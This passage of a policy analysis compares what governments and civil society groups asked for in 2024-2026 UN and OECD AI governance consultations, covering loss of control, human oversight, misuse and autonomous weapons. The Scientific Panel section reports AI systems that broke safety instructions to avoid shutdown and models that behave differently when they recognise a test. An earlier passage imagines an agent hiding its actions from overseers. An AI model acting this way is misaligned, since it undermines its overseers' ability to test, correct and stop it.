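The OECD's 2024 consultation on risk thresholds did not ask respondents to weigh safety against jobs or access, so its results cannot be used to rank the four concerns by region. The expert survey reported alongside it had a response rate of 44%, and about seven in ten of the people invited came from the OECD's own network. That network is a reasonable source of knowledge about thresholds, but it is built around an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, so it is poorly suited to finding out whether Ghana and Germany have different priorities. Agreement within the network would show that specialists with similar professional ties could settle on an approach, which the OECD would still have to test on governments outside its membership.

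The consultation before the Paris summit of February 2025 reached many more people. Its citizens' part drew 649 proposals from 11,661 participants, so at most about one participant in eighteen wrote a proposal alone. The rest mainly reacted to other people's ideas. The organisers asked how AI could serve the public good, which invites suggestions for useful projects more than warnings. Someone worried about engineered pandemics could have proposed a safeguard, but the question did not make anyone choose between that and, say, better AI tools for schools.

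An open online consultation like this one mostly attracts people who hear about it from the organisers or their partners, and the organisers here were largely French. Even a very large lead for one proposal would reflect only the views of those who took part. To treat it as a regional priority, an analyst would need to know where the participants lived and adjust for the countries that supplied most of them. The same problem applies, on a smaller scale, to the experts consulted separately.

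### From the submissions to the co-chairs' summary

The co-chairs of the Geneva meeting released an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the United Nations lists on its website:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
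- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them requires investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children from AI-related harms, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring everyone together.

Access carried over most fully of the four concerns. It takes up all of one area and part of another. The chairs also went further than many requests for access do by distinguishing, as CADE notes, the use of AI from the capacity to develop, shape and govern it. Governments had put capacity-building first in writing.

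None of the four areas is devoted to safety, which most other groups had put first. The areas do not mention loss of control or deliberate misuse. They come closest in the reference to weighing opportunities against risks and in the passage on children, since some of the worst harms to children, such as AI-generated abuse images, are misuse. Human oversight is also missing, although it had ranked high in the submissions and panellists in one of the closing sessions stressed it. Labour could fit only under "social and economic implications". Job losses and retraining received more attention at the side events, where they were part of one of the three main strands.

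Safety was omitted even though one of the four thematic sessions in Geneva was about safe, secure and trustworthy AI. A few days earlier, the new UN scientific panel had warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities, and participants in Geneva acknowledged the same gap, according to researchers writing for the Global Network Initiative. But the chairs were summarising two days of talks rather than counting written answers, and they were looking for points of agreement. Nearly everyone can support more investment in skills if the question of who pays is left open. Governments that worry about dangerous AI may still disagree about whether to restrict its development, which leaves chairs with little agreement to report.

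The same researchers also blame the programme's design. They object that the organisers put opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights, and that the meeting treated wider access to AI as good in itself. In their view, this left out the question of who profits when a poor country adopts an unreliable technology. They also found that the talks largely avoided AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. The mandate excluded warfare but not surveillance, a form of misuse that many governments would prefer not to discuss. The United States stayed out of the Dialogue or on its margins, so the government with authority over several of the leading AI developers contributed little to any convergence that the chairs observed.

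Human rights are surprisingly on the list, given that the speeches in Geneva suggested governments were divided on them. EJIL: Talk! reports that the joint statement by the G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and that the statements by Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred to international human rights law. This division, too, was not between North and South, since Japan left out human rights and Uruguay included them. The chairs may have found convergence by emphasising children, whose protection hardly any government would oppose. The Center on International Cooperation said child protection stood out in the summary, and the UN Secretary-General announced a child safety pledge at the meeting.

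Civil society groups had wanted a broader commitment. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, they listed what they wanted in the chairs' text and called for international human rights standards to underpin every discussion, including those on safety and access. The chairs at least partly met this request, writing that human rights must be considered throughout an AI system's life. The groups also asked for a larger role for people usually left out of such meetings. The chairs' fourth area supports wider participation in general terms but does not commit the UN to any particular change before the second Dialogue in May 2027.

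## Loss of control in the submissions

Few governments mention loss of control explicitly. When 27 governments and two groups of states addressed the opening plenary in Geneva on 6 July 2026, none used the phrase about AI systems, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript. They came closest when they asked for "human oversight" or "safety", but both terms also cover many other concerns. Some governments, including Libya and Saudi Arabia, raised nothing similar.

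UN officials use the phrase more freely. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a guide from a UN information centre, lists "loss of control" among the risks of AI, alongside crime and disinformation. The guide uses the phrase to mean that AI could become "harder to monitor and govern", a milder risk than a system nobody can stop.

A keyword search of these texts would mislead because speakers use the same words for different concerns. Georgia's president, Mikheil Kavelashvili, called for "effectively preventing existential risks", while Saudi Arabia's communications minister wanted the meeting to declare AI an "existential necessity", meaning that everyone needs access to it. "Control" can also refer to national independence. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that countries relying on foreign models risk "losing practical control"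 over standards and safeguards. That concern is about dependence on a foreign company, and it applies even if the AI system works exactly as its owner intends.

### Two meanings of "human oversight"

Suppose a welfare office uses AI to flag people whose benefits should stop. Human oversight could mean that a clerk reviews each flagged file and can overturn the recommendation before any payment ends. The system cannot act by itself, so the clerk needs only time, the relevant facts and the authority to disagree. The main danger is that the clerk approves everything without reading it. People would then lose benefits unjustly, but the office could still switch the system off at any time.

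Overseeing an advanced AI agent requires much more than reviewing individual decisions. The agent might hold passwords to many computers, direct other agents and take thousands of steps while its operator sleeps. To stop it, somebody has to notice a problem and cut off its access, or shut down the machines it runs on, before the damage becomes permanent. If the agent hides what it is doing, nobody may notice in time. The people with the technical means to stop it usually work for the company that runs it, often in another country. A state could therefore guarantee human review of every benefits decision and still be unable to stop an agent on a foreign company's servers.

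UN Secretary-General António Guterres covered both meanings of loss of control in one speech in Geneva. He warned that institutions are "not ready for machines that decide", which concerns systems that act by themselves. He then said that in justice, healthcare and policing "humans must decide and answer", which is closer to the clerk's job.

The Panel found that oversight is "not yet operationalized as a measurable requirement", meaning there is no agreed standard for when a person must be able to intervene, which actions must be reversible, or who answers for them. The experts added that a human reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. They would rather assign people to tasks that involve high uncertainty or ethical judgement, or that software cannot yet check. A government that asks for "human oversight" without specifying these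 details could claim to have it already.

### What governments said in Geneva

Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, spoke for the EU and its member states at the meeting on 6 and 7 July. The published text, the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), mentions neither loss of control nor human oversight. The passages closest to these topics are about the most advanced AI, which Viola said was reaching capabilities "unimaginable only a few months or even weeks ago". Viola warned of a "race to the bottom" in which developers pursue technical advances at any cost, and said recent developments had shown the importance of preparing across borders.

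Such preparation would help as much against a cyberattack as against a system that nobody could stop. The threat to power grids that Viola described came from people using AI as a weapon. The speech also promoted an "AI-first approach" to the economy. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the omission of oversight does not show that the EU considers it unimportant.

The table compares the EU's wording with the closest phrases from other governments. The other governments' phrases all come from statements on 6 July, and some speeches are quoted from an interpreter's English.

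| Speaker | Region | Nearest phrase | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Europe | "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness" | Safety of advanced AI in general |
| Georgia | Eastern Europe | "effectively preventing existential risks" | Catastrophic risk, cause unspecified |
| Eswatini | Africa | "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority" | Power over how AI systems develop |
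| Lesotho | Africa | "meaningful human oversight" | Review of decisions on rights and public services |
| China | Asia | "balancing between development and safety" | Safety in general |
| Cambodia | Asia | "anticipate challenges before they materialize" | Risk in general |
| El Salvador | Latin America | "oversight in decisions that affect fundamental rights" | Review of particular decisions |
| United Arab Emirates | Gulf | "shape technology to avoid tyranny" | Decisions by AI agents; concentrated power |
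| Qatar | Gulf | "Dangers of insecure models do not know borders" | Safety and security in general |

Eswatini came closest to describing loss of control. Its prime minister, Russell Dlamini, said AI systems must not regulate themselves or set their own course of growth. He also called voluntary principles insufficient and asked for rules that outsiders can audit. But most of his speech was about culture, development and children, and he did not explain how a system might escape human authority.

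El Salvador and Lesotho meant something like the clerk's review. El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, based the demand for human judgement partly on court rulings about AI in public administration and the justice system, and said the challenge was not to slow technological progress. Lesotho wanted its existing sector regulators to supervise AI, each in its own sector.

Eswatini, Lesotho and El Salvador were the only governments in that session to call for human oversight of civilian AI. None of the five Western European governments did, although Luxembourg's prime minister insisted on human judgement in war. One would expect the opposite if concern about control belonged to rich countries. But 27 speeches are a small sample, and speakers did not have equal time. Presidents, vice-presidents and prime ministers had five minutes, while other ministers had three before the organisers switched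 off the microphone. Georgia, Eswatini and El Salvador had the longer slot. Kenya's minister, who had asked for a "common baseline for safety", ran out of time mid-sentence.

Asian governments mostly spoke of risk in general terms. China's industry minister said that AI brings unforeseen risks, and proposed ethics reviews. Cambodia's minister wanted governance to enable AI's potential, "not constrain it", but also asked for technical training for regulators, early information about new AI capabilities and shared monitoring of incidents. All three would help a government notice a system slipping out of control, though the minister did not mention that purpose. Lebanon's minister said that no country could fight off "AI models gone wild" alone, without explaining what the models might do.

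The United Arab Emirates' AI minister, Omar Al Olama, began with the behaviour of AI itself, arguing that because AI agents now make decisions, people may come to call them merciful or tyrannical, as they do rulers. Al Olama proposed wider access, investment in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America, and independent institutions such as the UN. These remedies would mainly restrain the people who own AI. Having more countries own similar systems would not make it easier to stop one that ignored its owner.

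Zambia, speaking for a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building, proposed sharing risk-assessment tools and safety-test data, but said that the group started from the premise that "AI is a safe, secure, and trustworthy technology". If the transcript is accurate, these states took this for granted, although the Panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, had told the same room earlier that morning that nobody can guarantee it.

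### Civil society and academics

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, responded to the UN's 2026 call with its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It identified the central problem as "the ungoverned transfer of autonomy from humans to systems" that are opaque, unaccountable and hard to reverse. CFG proposes to measure an "autonomy gap", the difference between the autonomy that the law allows a system and the autonomy that the system has in practice. For example, there would be an autonomy gap if the law allowed AI only to recommend which welfare payments to stop, but staff at a welfare office let the AI stop payments without review.

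CFG asks governments to report on such gaps every year and leading developers to submit data on what their systems can do and how independently they operate. It also asks the UN to study whether future generations will be able to reverse today's choices. People could gradually lose control even if every system follows its instructions. For example, an office that has dismissed the staff who knew how to assess claims cannot easily return the decisions to people.

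CFG offers its Enforcement Tracker, a record of public enforcement actions under EU digital laws, as a model for the proposed measurement. But the number of such actions shows how often regulators intervene, not how much autonomy AI systems have. A country with few actions may have law-abiding companies or an idle regulator. CFG's idea of autonomy is also very broad, covering systems that interfere with people's thinking as well as agents that nobody can stop, so support for autonomy reports would not show how many governments fear a catastrophe.

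Bryson, writing from Germany, rejects talk of AI itself as an existential threat and regards it as a manufactured object, usually a product. Bryson argues that its makers should owe due diligence and face legal liability, and that AI should express its operators' intentions, which lets others hold the operators to account for how they use it. Bryson's greatest concern is the "false narrative" that AI can replace humans, together with governments investing less in people's health and education.

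Liability gives companies a strong reason to take care, and it suits cases where someone can stop the system and pay for the damage. It would work less well for a disaster too large for any company to pay for. It also depends on careful operators being able to make a system do what they intend, and the Scientific Panel doubts that they can do this with highly autonomous systems.

Yi Zeng of Renmin University in China told the Geneva plenary how hard it is to check what an AI system will do. Zeng described tests that turned about ten ethical principles into 90 more specific points. Language models gave good answers about 98% of the time, but when the testers asked each question in 100 different ways, the figure fell to 58%. A regulator who asked each question only once would have trusted the models far too much. Zeng concluded that AI development needs red lines, meaning uses or behaviours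 that states agree to prohibit.

Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), three staff members of the non-profit AI Safety Asia, wrote in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that Asia and the Pacific had "barely moved the needle" on catastrophic and existential risk because policymakers were struggling to keep pace with foreign technology. They asked the UN for a permanent workstream on these risks, with members from every region and the power to commission independent technical assessments.

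This is an opinion article from an organisation that works on AI safety, and it cites no survey of officials. Still, it does not treat safety as competing with development. It describes capacity-building as the foundation of AI governance and calls for people harmed by AI today to help shape the rules. Bryson, the researcher in Germany, wanted the UN to drop existential risk, and the article took the opposite position. This is the reverse of what we would expect if priorities simply divided between rich and poor regions.

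### The Scientific Panel's findings and their reception

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue. It concluded, "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." Several findings support this. AI agents can do longer tasks with less supervision, and in one study the length of software tasks they could complete doubled every four to seven months. Nobody can guarantee scientifically that agents will follow instructions, and the Panel reported growing evidence that they already sometimes fail to. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

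Testing is becoming less reliable as well. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a good result is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Governments mostly see only the test data that companies choose to share. According to the Panel, researchers are developing ways to look inside a model for signs of dishonesty, but outsiders would need deeper access to closed models to use these methods. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up AI progress, which could leave people trying to control systems that outsmart them.

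The Panel did not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and a system that resists shutdown in a laboratory may rarely do so in ordinary use. UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* quotes Bengio as saying that science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which does not mean that such harm is probable. However, the warning about control reflects the views of scientists from more than one country. The findings had to satisfy experts from every region, including China, India, Nigeria and Brazil, although members did not have to endorse every point. Co-chair Maria Ressa, from the Philippines, called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

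Governments welcomed the report and drew different lessons from it. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, said the report confirmed developing countries' concerns about the concentration of AI and the need for investment. Lesotho stressed that policy would decide whether AI widened inequality. Algeria thanked the Panel, then raised the gap between countries, scattered international efforts, and principles that had not led to practical results. Spain, which had hosted the Panel in Madrid, spoke of growing cyber risks, biological risks and risks to democracy, and asked for independent evaluation. Luxembourg's prime minister expected the report to help leaders make the right choices. Viola praised it as a factual baseline and asked that the experts remain free of outside pressure.

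None of these six speakers repeated the finding that there are no reliable methods of control. Spain's request for independent evaluation comes closest, since evaluators might detect a dangerous system before its release. Some delegations had probably drafted their speeches before the report came out, and the G77 has to agree on a joint text. They had only five days to absorb an argument about AI models that can detect when they are being tested. The responses are therefore better evidence of what governments already cared about than of what they thought of the Panel's warning.

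Developing countries may also have a different disaster in mind. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador and a co-chair of the Dialogue, told UN News that they worry about a "worst-case scenario" in which AI develops so fast that they can never catch up.

### Does loss of control crowd out present harms?

Some critics regard loss of control as a rich-country concern that takes attention away from people whom AI already harms. The Global South Alliance came close to this position when it objected to governance shaped mainly by "hypothetical future risks". Other texts supply parts of the case without drawing the same conclusion. For the Global South, AI is "first and foremost a development issue", according to the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), and Guatemala told the plenary that discussing risks and standards "is not enough".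 In full, the argument has four premises:

1. AI already harms people through exploitative work and exclusion, for example, while a disastrous loss of control remains hypothetical.
2. Fear of losing control comes mainly from the rich countries where companies build advanced AI.
3. Attention and money are limited, so whatever goes to loss of control leaves less for present harms.
4. Developing countries suffer most from present harms and have little at stake in the control of advanced systems.

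It would follow that global governance should deal with present harms first and leave loss of control to the countries that build the systems.

No catastrophic loss of control has happened, as the critics say, but the Panel's examples of agents that violated instructions are small, real cases of the same problem. Waiting for a large one could be a mistake, because governments might be unable to repair the damage. One could say the same of any imaginable disaster, so this alone does not show how much effort to spend on prevention. Loss of control is worth preparing for because early failures have already occurred.

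The claim that fear of losing control of AI comes mainly from rich countries is weak. In the UN's 2024 survey of experts, those from outside the West rated unintended autonomous actions by AI somewhat higher on average than Western experts did. Eswatini's statement and the article from AI Safety Asia also count against the claim. Rich countries do dominate the institutions that define and study the risk, such as the OECD's expert network on thresholds. Bąk and colleagues also object to this dominance, but their solution is to include other regions in the work.

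Whether attention to control displaces other concerns depends on the setting. In a two-day meeting with three-minute speeches, time spent on one subject leaves less for others. In Geneva, though, concern about access seems to have displaced attention to control, because the co-chairs' areas of convergence gave access a prominent place and safety none of its own. The same spending can also serve both control and other concerns. A regulator with engineers who can test a foreign model could check whether it exceeds its instructions and whether it gives dangerous answers in the local language, which the Panel found more common where training data is scarce. But limiting the release of powerful models for anyone to download could reduce poorer countries' access.

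The least convincing part of the argument is that developing countries have little at stake. A health ministry might run its clinics' records on an AI agent from abroad. If the agent started altering files, the ministry could not inspect the model, and might have to choose between leaving it on and closing the clinics. Kenya's minister complained that countries using technology designed elsewhere were "bearing risks and harms they did not create". The Panel also found the Global South disproportionately exposed, because it relies on foreign software and has limited ability to contain damage. The Panel was writing about security and environmental risks in general, but the same dependence would make a loss of control harder to handle. A catastrophe that caused mass death would also be unlikely to stay within the country that built the system.

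The argument is a good reason to fund work on present harms and to let poorer countries help define the risks, but not to leave those countries out of decisions about control.

### Disagreement or lack of staff

Governments that do not mention loss of control may have considered it and given it a lower priority, or they may have nobody who can assess it. A ministry without engineers will find it easier to write about internet access than about models that behave differently when tested. The Panel cited UN figures showing that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Cambodia's request for technical training fits the second explanation, as does the account from AI Safety Asia.

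A shortage of staff cannot be the whole explanation. The Panel reported that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI. China and the EU, which can draw on many specialists, did not name loss of control in Geneva either. Eswatini, one of Africa's smallest states, came close to naming it. A small government may also take the danger seriously but see no way to influence the companies that build advanced systems. Such a government could sensibly spend three minutes asking for computing power and training, which it might get.

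An experiment could test whether governments leave out loss of control because they lack knowledge or because they disagree. Suppose the UN gave 20 of 40 willing governments, chosen at random, a technical briefing on the Panel's findings and then asked all 40 for their priorities. If 12 of the briefed governments and 4 of the others named loss of control, lack of information would explain much of the omission. If only 4 in each group named it, disagreement or lack of influence would be a more likely explanation. The UN could then ask whether governments would support a rule on control if funding for access were already secure. Those that said yes had probably been choosing priorities they thought they could get, and any that still refused would have a real objection to the rule.

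Without an experiment, analysts could follow the same governments over time and see whether they mention loss of control more often after hiring technical staff. Simply comparing countries with and without such staff would be less reliable, because governments already worried about AI are more likely to hire them. The reasons governments give would also help. If a government has read the Panel's report and explains why it puts other risks first, it disagrees about priorities, even if it employs few engineers. By the second Dialogue in May 2027, governments will have had ten months to study the report, so it will be harder to explain silence on loss of control by a lack of time.

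## Misuse by criminals, companies and states

Governments are more familiar with misuse than with loss of control, and regions differ more on whose misuse worries them than on whether misuse matters. In the UN's 2024 survey of experts, the highest and lowest regional averages for malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors were only 0.25 points apart, excluding Eastern Europe, which had 13 respondents. The gap was 0.40 for harmful use by companies and 0.53 for harmful use by states. African experts were the most worried about harmful use by states, and Asia-Pacific experts were the least worried.

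### Three kinds of misuse

Criminals and terrorists use AI to break into computer networks, defraud people and produce images of child abuse, and some may try to make a biological weapon with it. Nearly all of this is already illegal, so the difficulty is catching the offenders or keeping the tools away from them. Misuse by companies is more often legal. For example, a company might design a chatbot to keep lonely teenagers talking, or collect people's recordings without asking. States are the hardest to restrain because a government can legalize its own misuse, such as spying on its critics.

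Some cases fit more than one category. A government may pay a private firm to flood another country's social media with fake posts. The same AI model could help a terrorist or a state laboratory modify a pathogen.

The table compares two civil society coalitions with four governments. The coalitions answered the UN's 2026 call for inputs on civilian AI. The governments answered a 2025 request about military AI, and the UN published their replies in the Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). The difference in questions explains at least part of the governments' silence on companies.

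| Respondent | Criminals and terrorists | Companies | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global South Alliance | Online abuse of women | Experiments in countries without rules; no accountability across borders | Public bodies with little oversight |
| Global Digital Rights Coalition | AI-generated intimate images | Data extraction; exploited labour | Reprisals against people who take part in the Dialogue |
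| Argentina | Autonomous systems in the hands of armed groups | None | None |
| Austria | Malware, faked content, help with making weapons | None | Disinformation as part of "hybrid strategies" |
| Chile | Weapons of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists | None | Spread of such weapons among states |
| China | Proliferation in general | None | Major powers that seek military superiority |

Concern about armed groups extends beyond rich countries. In 2024 the UN also asked for views on autonomous weapons, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots summarised the answers in *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). CARICOM, the Caribbean bloc, warned that such weapons could reach criminals and terrorists. The West African bloc ECOWAS, Honduras, Fiji and New Zealand raised the same concern about non-state actors. Several of these governments already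 face gangs or insurgents better armed than their police.

### Two coalitions and the governments

The Global South Alliance concentrates on companies. One of its complaints is "ethics dumping", the use of experimental AI in countries that have no rules against it. For instance, a company that needs approval to try a diagnostic program on patients in Europe might test it first in a country that requires no approval. The Alliance adds that people have no effective way to hold a company based in another country to account. This lets both private and public actors leave others to deal with the harm.

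Some of this complaint is not about misuse in the strict sense. The company in the example knowingly exposes patients to a risk but does not want them harmed. Taking people's data without consent is a clearer case of misuse because it is deliberate.

The Global Digital Rights Coalition also writes about data extraction, and gives more attention to abuse by individuals. It calls nonconsensual AI-generated intimate images one of the most concrete and fastest-growing harms. It wants companies and governments to assess the human rights risks of AI before and after release, covering both general models and the products built on them. It would prohibit any technology that cannot be operated in line with human rights law.

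Both coalitions want the UN to help states temporarily halt AI that poses too great a risk, as its human rights office had already recommended. The Global Digital Rights Coalition argues that a halt would give regulators time to build their skills and would prevent "irreversible harms". This resembles the usual argument for precautions against catastrophe, though the same submission dismisses "hypothetical future risks". The Coalition seems to object less to precaution than to a safety agenda that leaves out people AI already harms.

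Neither coalition mentions cyberattacks or biological weapons, which many governments think of first. According to the United Nations, several states warned in 2025 of AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and of disinformation that could influence elections. Austria explained how AI could help people acquire weapons. Language models supply expertise on request, from blueprints for small arms to the modification of pathogens, so a weapons programme needs fewer specialists, which also makes it harder for other countries to detect. Austria pointed out that AI can help investigators too, for example by finding suspicious payments.

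Companies appear in the governments' replies mainly as suppliers. Governments listed "excessive reliance on external providers" among the technical risks, which is a concern about depending on a company rather than about misuse by it. Some governments wanted national rules to make the private sector comply with international law. Defence ministries are more concerned with whether companies will deliver than with protecting people from them, which is the coalitions' concern.

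### Why governments seldom list misuse by governments

Government submissions barely mention surveillance and repression at home. The most obvious reason is that a government raising these issues would be accusing itself. If its police use facial recognition at demonstrations, the interior ministry will call this crime prevention, and its officials may well see the draft before the foreign ministry sends it.

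Governments tend to criticise each other only in general terms, because they may need each other's votes and know that the others can reply in kind. China, for example, urged governments, above all "the major Powers", not to pursue outright military dominance through AI. It named no country, though most readers probably thought of the United States. Open criticism is even harder in joint statements, since a bloc such as the G77 includes governments that would be among the accused.

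The rules of each forum also give governments a reason to stay silent. The Global Dialogue excludes military AI. The European Union's AI Act, which many campaigners treat as a model, also exempts systems for military, defence or national security purposes, as Austria noted in its reply.

Several states told the UN in 2024 that police might use autonomous weapons in ways that violate human rights. The State of Palestine warned that weapons designed to target people would encourage surveillance and mass data collection. Most governments did not mention state surveillance, but this is weak evidence of how seriously they take it.

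Consultations therefore rely largely on civil society groups to report state repression, and members of these groups can be at risk themselves. The Global Digital Rights Coalition asked the UN to prevent and respond to "reprisals and intimidation" against people who take part in the Dialogue. Activists who expect a visit from the police are unlikely to file submissions under their own names, so written consultations probably understate repression most in the countries where it is worst.

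### The red lines requested

The Global South Alliance first asks for red lines based on risks to human rights, democracy and "societal well-being". The Global Digital Rights Coalition would base them on human rights law alone. The narrower basis is safer because a government could easily decide that a satirical video of its president threatens societal well-being, but would find it harder to justify banning the video under human rights law, which protects free expression.

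The two coalitions were more specific after the Geneva meeting. On 31 July 2026, they and three other groups published a joint report through the Global Network Initiative, asking the co-chairs to call for prohibitions or moratoria on six kinds of AI system or practice. They described the list as illustrative. The two right-hand columns below are an assessment of each item, not part of the joint report.

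| Red line requested | Who would usually be responsible | Link to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric mass surveillance, such as facial recognition across a whole city | States | None directly |
| Social scoring that leads to worse treatment | States, sometimes companies | None directly |
| Manipulative or deceptive design | Companies | Weak |
| AI that enables lethal force | States and armed groups | Possible in a large war |
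| AI targeting decisions without meaningful human control | States | Possible, if machines escalate a conflict |
| AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Terrorists, states, and companies that release such AI | Direct |

Only the last item is mainly about catastrophic risk. Mass surveillance and social scoring can ruin many lives and help a dictatorship survive, but they do not cause mass death by themselves. The risk from the two military items depends on scale. A single drone that attacks the wrong house harms one family, but thousands of weapons reacting to one another could start a war that no government intended.

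The inclusion of biological and nuclear threats is surprising because one of the five groups, the Delhi-led coalition MAP-AI, had told the UN in spring that the Dialogue should move beyond those dangers. But the two positions are consistent, since a group can want a danger to take up less of the agenda and still want it prohibited. Anyone judging whether red lines can win a coalition would miss such support by only counting how often respondents mention a danger.

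The coalitions argue that human rights law already determines which uses of AI states cannot justify. This works well for surveillance, where courts have long asked whether an intrusion is necessary and proportionate, but less well for biological weapons. Treaties already ban these weapons, and some governments stressed in 2025 that the bans also cover using AI to make them. But the treaties bind states, and the red line would have to apply to a company whose model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Regulators would also have to decide when a model "meaningfully" increases the threat. They could compare how far people get with and without its help, but governments would still have to agree on how much help is too much.

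The proposed ban on AI that enables lethal force is worded too broadly. An army might use AI to read satellite images, plan fuel deliveries and guide missiles, all of which enable lethal force in some sense. Hardly any government with a modern army would accept a ban on all three. The request for human control over targeting is much closer to what governments themselves have proposed.

### Who wants a treaty on autonomous weapons

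An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In resolution 78/241, adopted in December 2023, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on such weapons. A year later, in resolution 79/239, it made a similar request about other military uses of AI. The replies are among the best evidence on government priorities, because each government responds under its own name on a subject where it may have to change its own conduct.

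The table counts the individual replies printed in each of two United Nations reports, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and the 2025 report on military AI. It includes the United States in the Western European and Others group and the State of Palestine, a UN observer, in the Asia-Pacific group.

| Regional group | Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Military AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| African | 3 | 1 |
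| Asia-Pacific | 11 | 8 |
| Eastern European | 4 | 4 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 6 | 5 |
| Western European and Others | 19 | 13 |
| Total | 43 | 31 |

Western governments sent more than 40% of the replies in both years. Only 3 of Africa's 54 governments replied individually in 2024, and only Egypt did in 2025. But Nigeria joined a reply by 14 governments that had drafted a treaty text, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights answered the second request.

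Other publications give a much higher total for 2024. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, put it at 73 states, which is the 42 member states that wrote individually plus the signatories of two joint replies and the members of the European Union. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, compare the 73 with the 31 replies of 2025 and suggest that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons than on military AI in general. They may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the number of individual replies fell from 43 to 31.

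The next table sorts governments by their position on a binding treaty, using the summaries by Stop Killer Robots. The summaries cover 49 individual replies, six more than the UN's report. Bulgaria counts as a supporter because it wanted a new protocol to an existing weapons convention, and such a protocol would be binding.

| Regional group | Want a treaty | Oppose one, at least for now | Undecided or another position |
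|---|---|---|---|
| African | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Asia-Pacific | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Eastern European | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Western European and Others | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 30 | 8 | 11 |

All 11 governments in Latin America and the Caribbean that replied wanted a treaty. The campaign also wants one, so it may have read some replies generously, and it warns that translation errors are possible. But leaders from the region had already called for a treaty, together with Spain, Portugal and Andorra, at a summit in 2023.

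The eight countries that opposed a treaty were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They come from three regional groups and include both rich and developing countries. Most have advanced arms industries or face a well-armed rival, which seems to explain their position better than region does. India's rival Pakistan wanted a treaty. Germany, Norway and the Netherlands were also in favour, so wealth and military alliances do not determine a country's position either.

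China took its own position, proposing to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, following an earlier ban on blinding lasers, and to cover "acceptable" ones in a separate legal instrument. It warned that broad prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence. China's proposed ban might be very narrow, depending on which weapons governments agreed to call unacceptable.

### Is existing law enough?

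Opponents of new restrictions accept that existing law covers autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians. A weapon that cannot meet these requirements is illegal to use, whether a person or a computer chooses the target. The United Kingdom saw "no gap" in how the law applies, and Russia found no convincing reason for new restrictions.

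Other opponents of a treaty had different reasons. Australia wanted governments to agree on how existing law applies before writing more, and the United States thought the time was not right. Israel argued that such weapons can serve humanitarian as well as military purposes. In theory, a weapon could spare civilians by identifying its target more precisely than a frightened soldier would, and a treaty might prohibit that weapon.

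Supporters of a treaty reply that a general duty to protect civilians does not define how much a person must know about an attack, or how long a weapon may search for targets on its own. States that have joined the relevant protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check that new weapons are legal, but they have no prescribed method and need not publish the results. Sri Lanka considered such checks inadequate without binding rules. Guatemala raised the question of punishment, because a weapon cannot be convicted of a crime.

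Supporters of a treaty have the better argument here. Two armies could apply the existing law in good faith and still reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon, and nobody else would learn why. A treaty could at least set common limits, such as a maximum area or duration for an attack. It would not end the secrecy unless governments also accepted some form of inspection. Software is much harder to inspect than missiles, because an army can change it after the inspectors leave.

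### Military AI and nuclear command

The 2025 request covered many uses, including intelligence, logistics, cyberdefence and advice to commanders. Governments saw more benefits in these uses than in autonomous weapons. They expected AI to speed up analysis, reduce human error and help monitor ceasefires. They again disagreed about binding rules, but the United Nations summary does not name the governments on each side. Argentina warned in its reply against "general or premature regulations", although a year earlier Stop Killer Robots had counted it among the supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

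Nuclear command is the part of this subject most closely tied to catastrophic risk. An early-warning program might mistake a satellite launch for a missile attack. Political leaders would have minutes to respond, and officers who trusted the program might not question it. Several governments said people must keep control of nuclear weapons, and some noted that certain nuclear powers had already promised this. In 2024, others feared that an army might put nuclear warheads on autonomous weapons.

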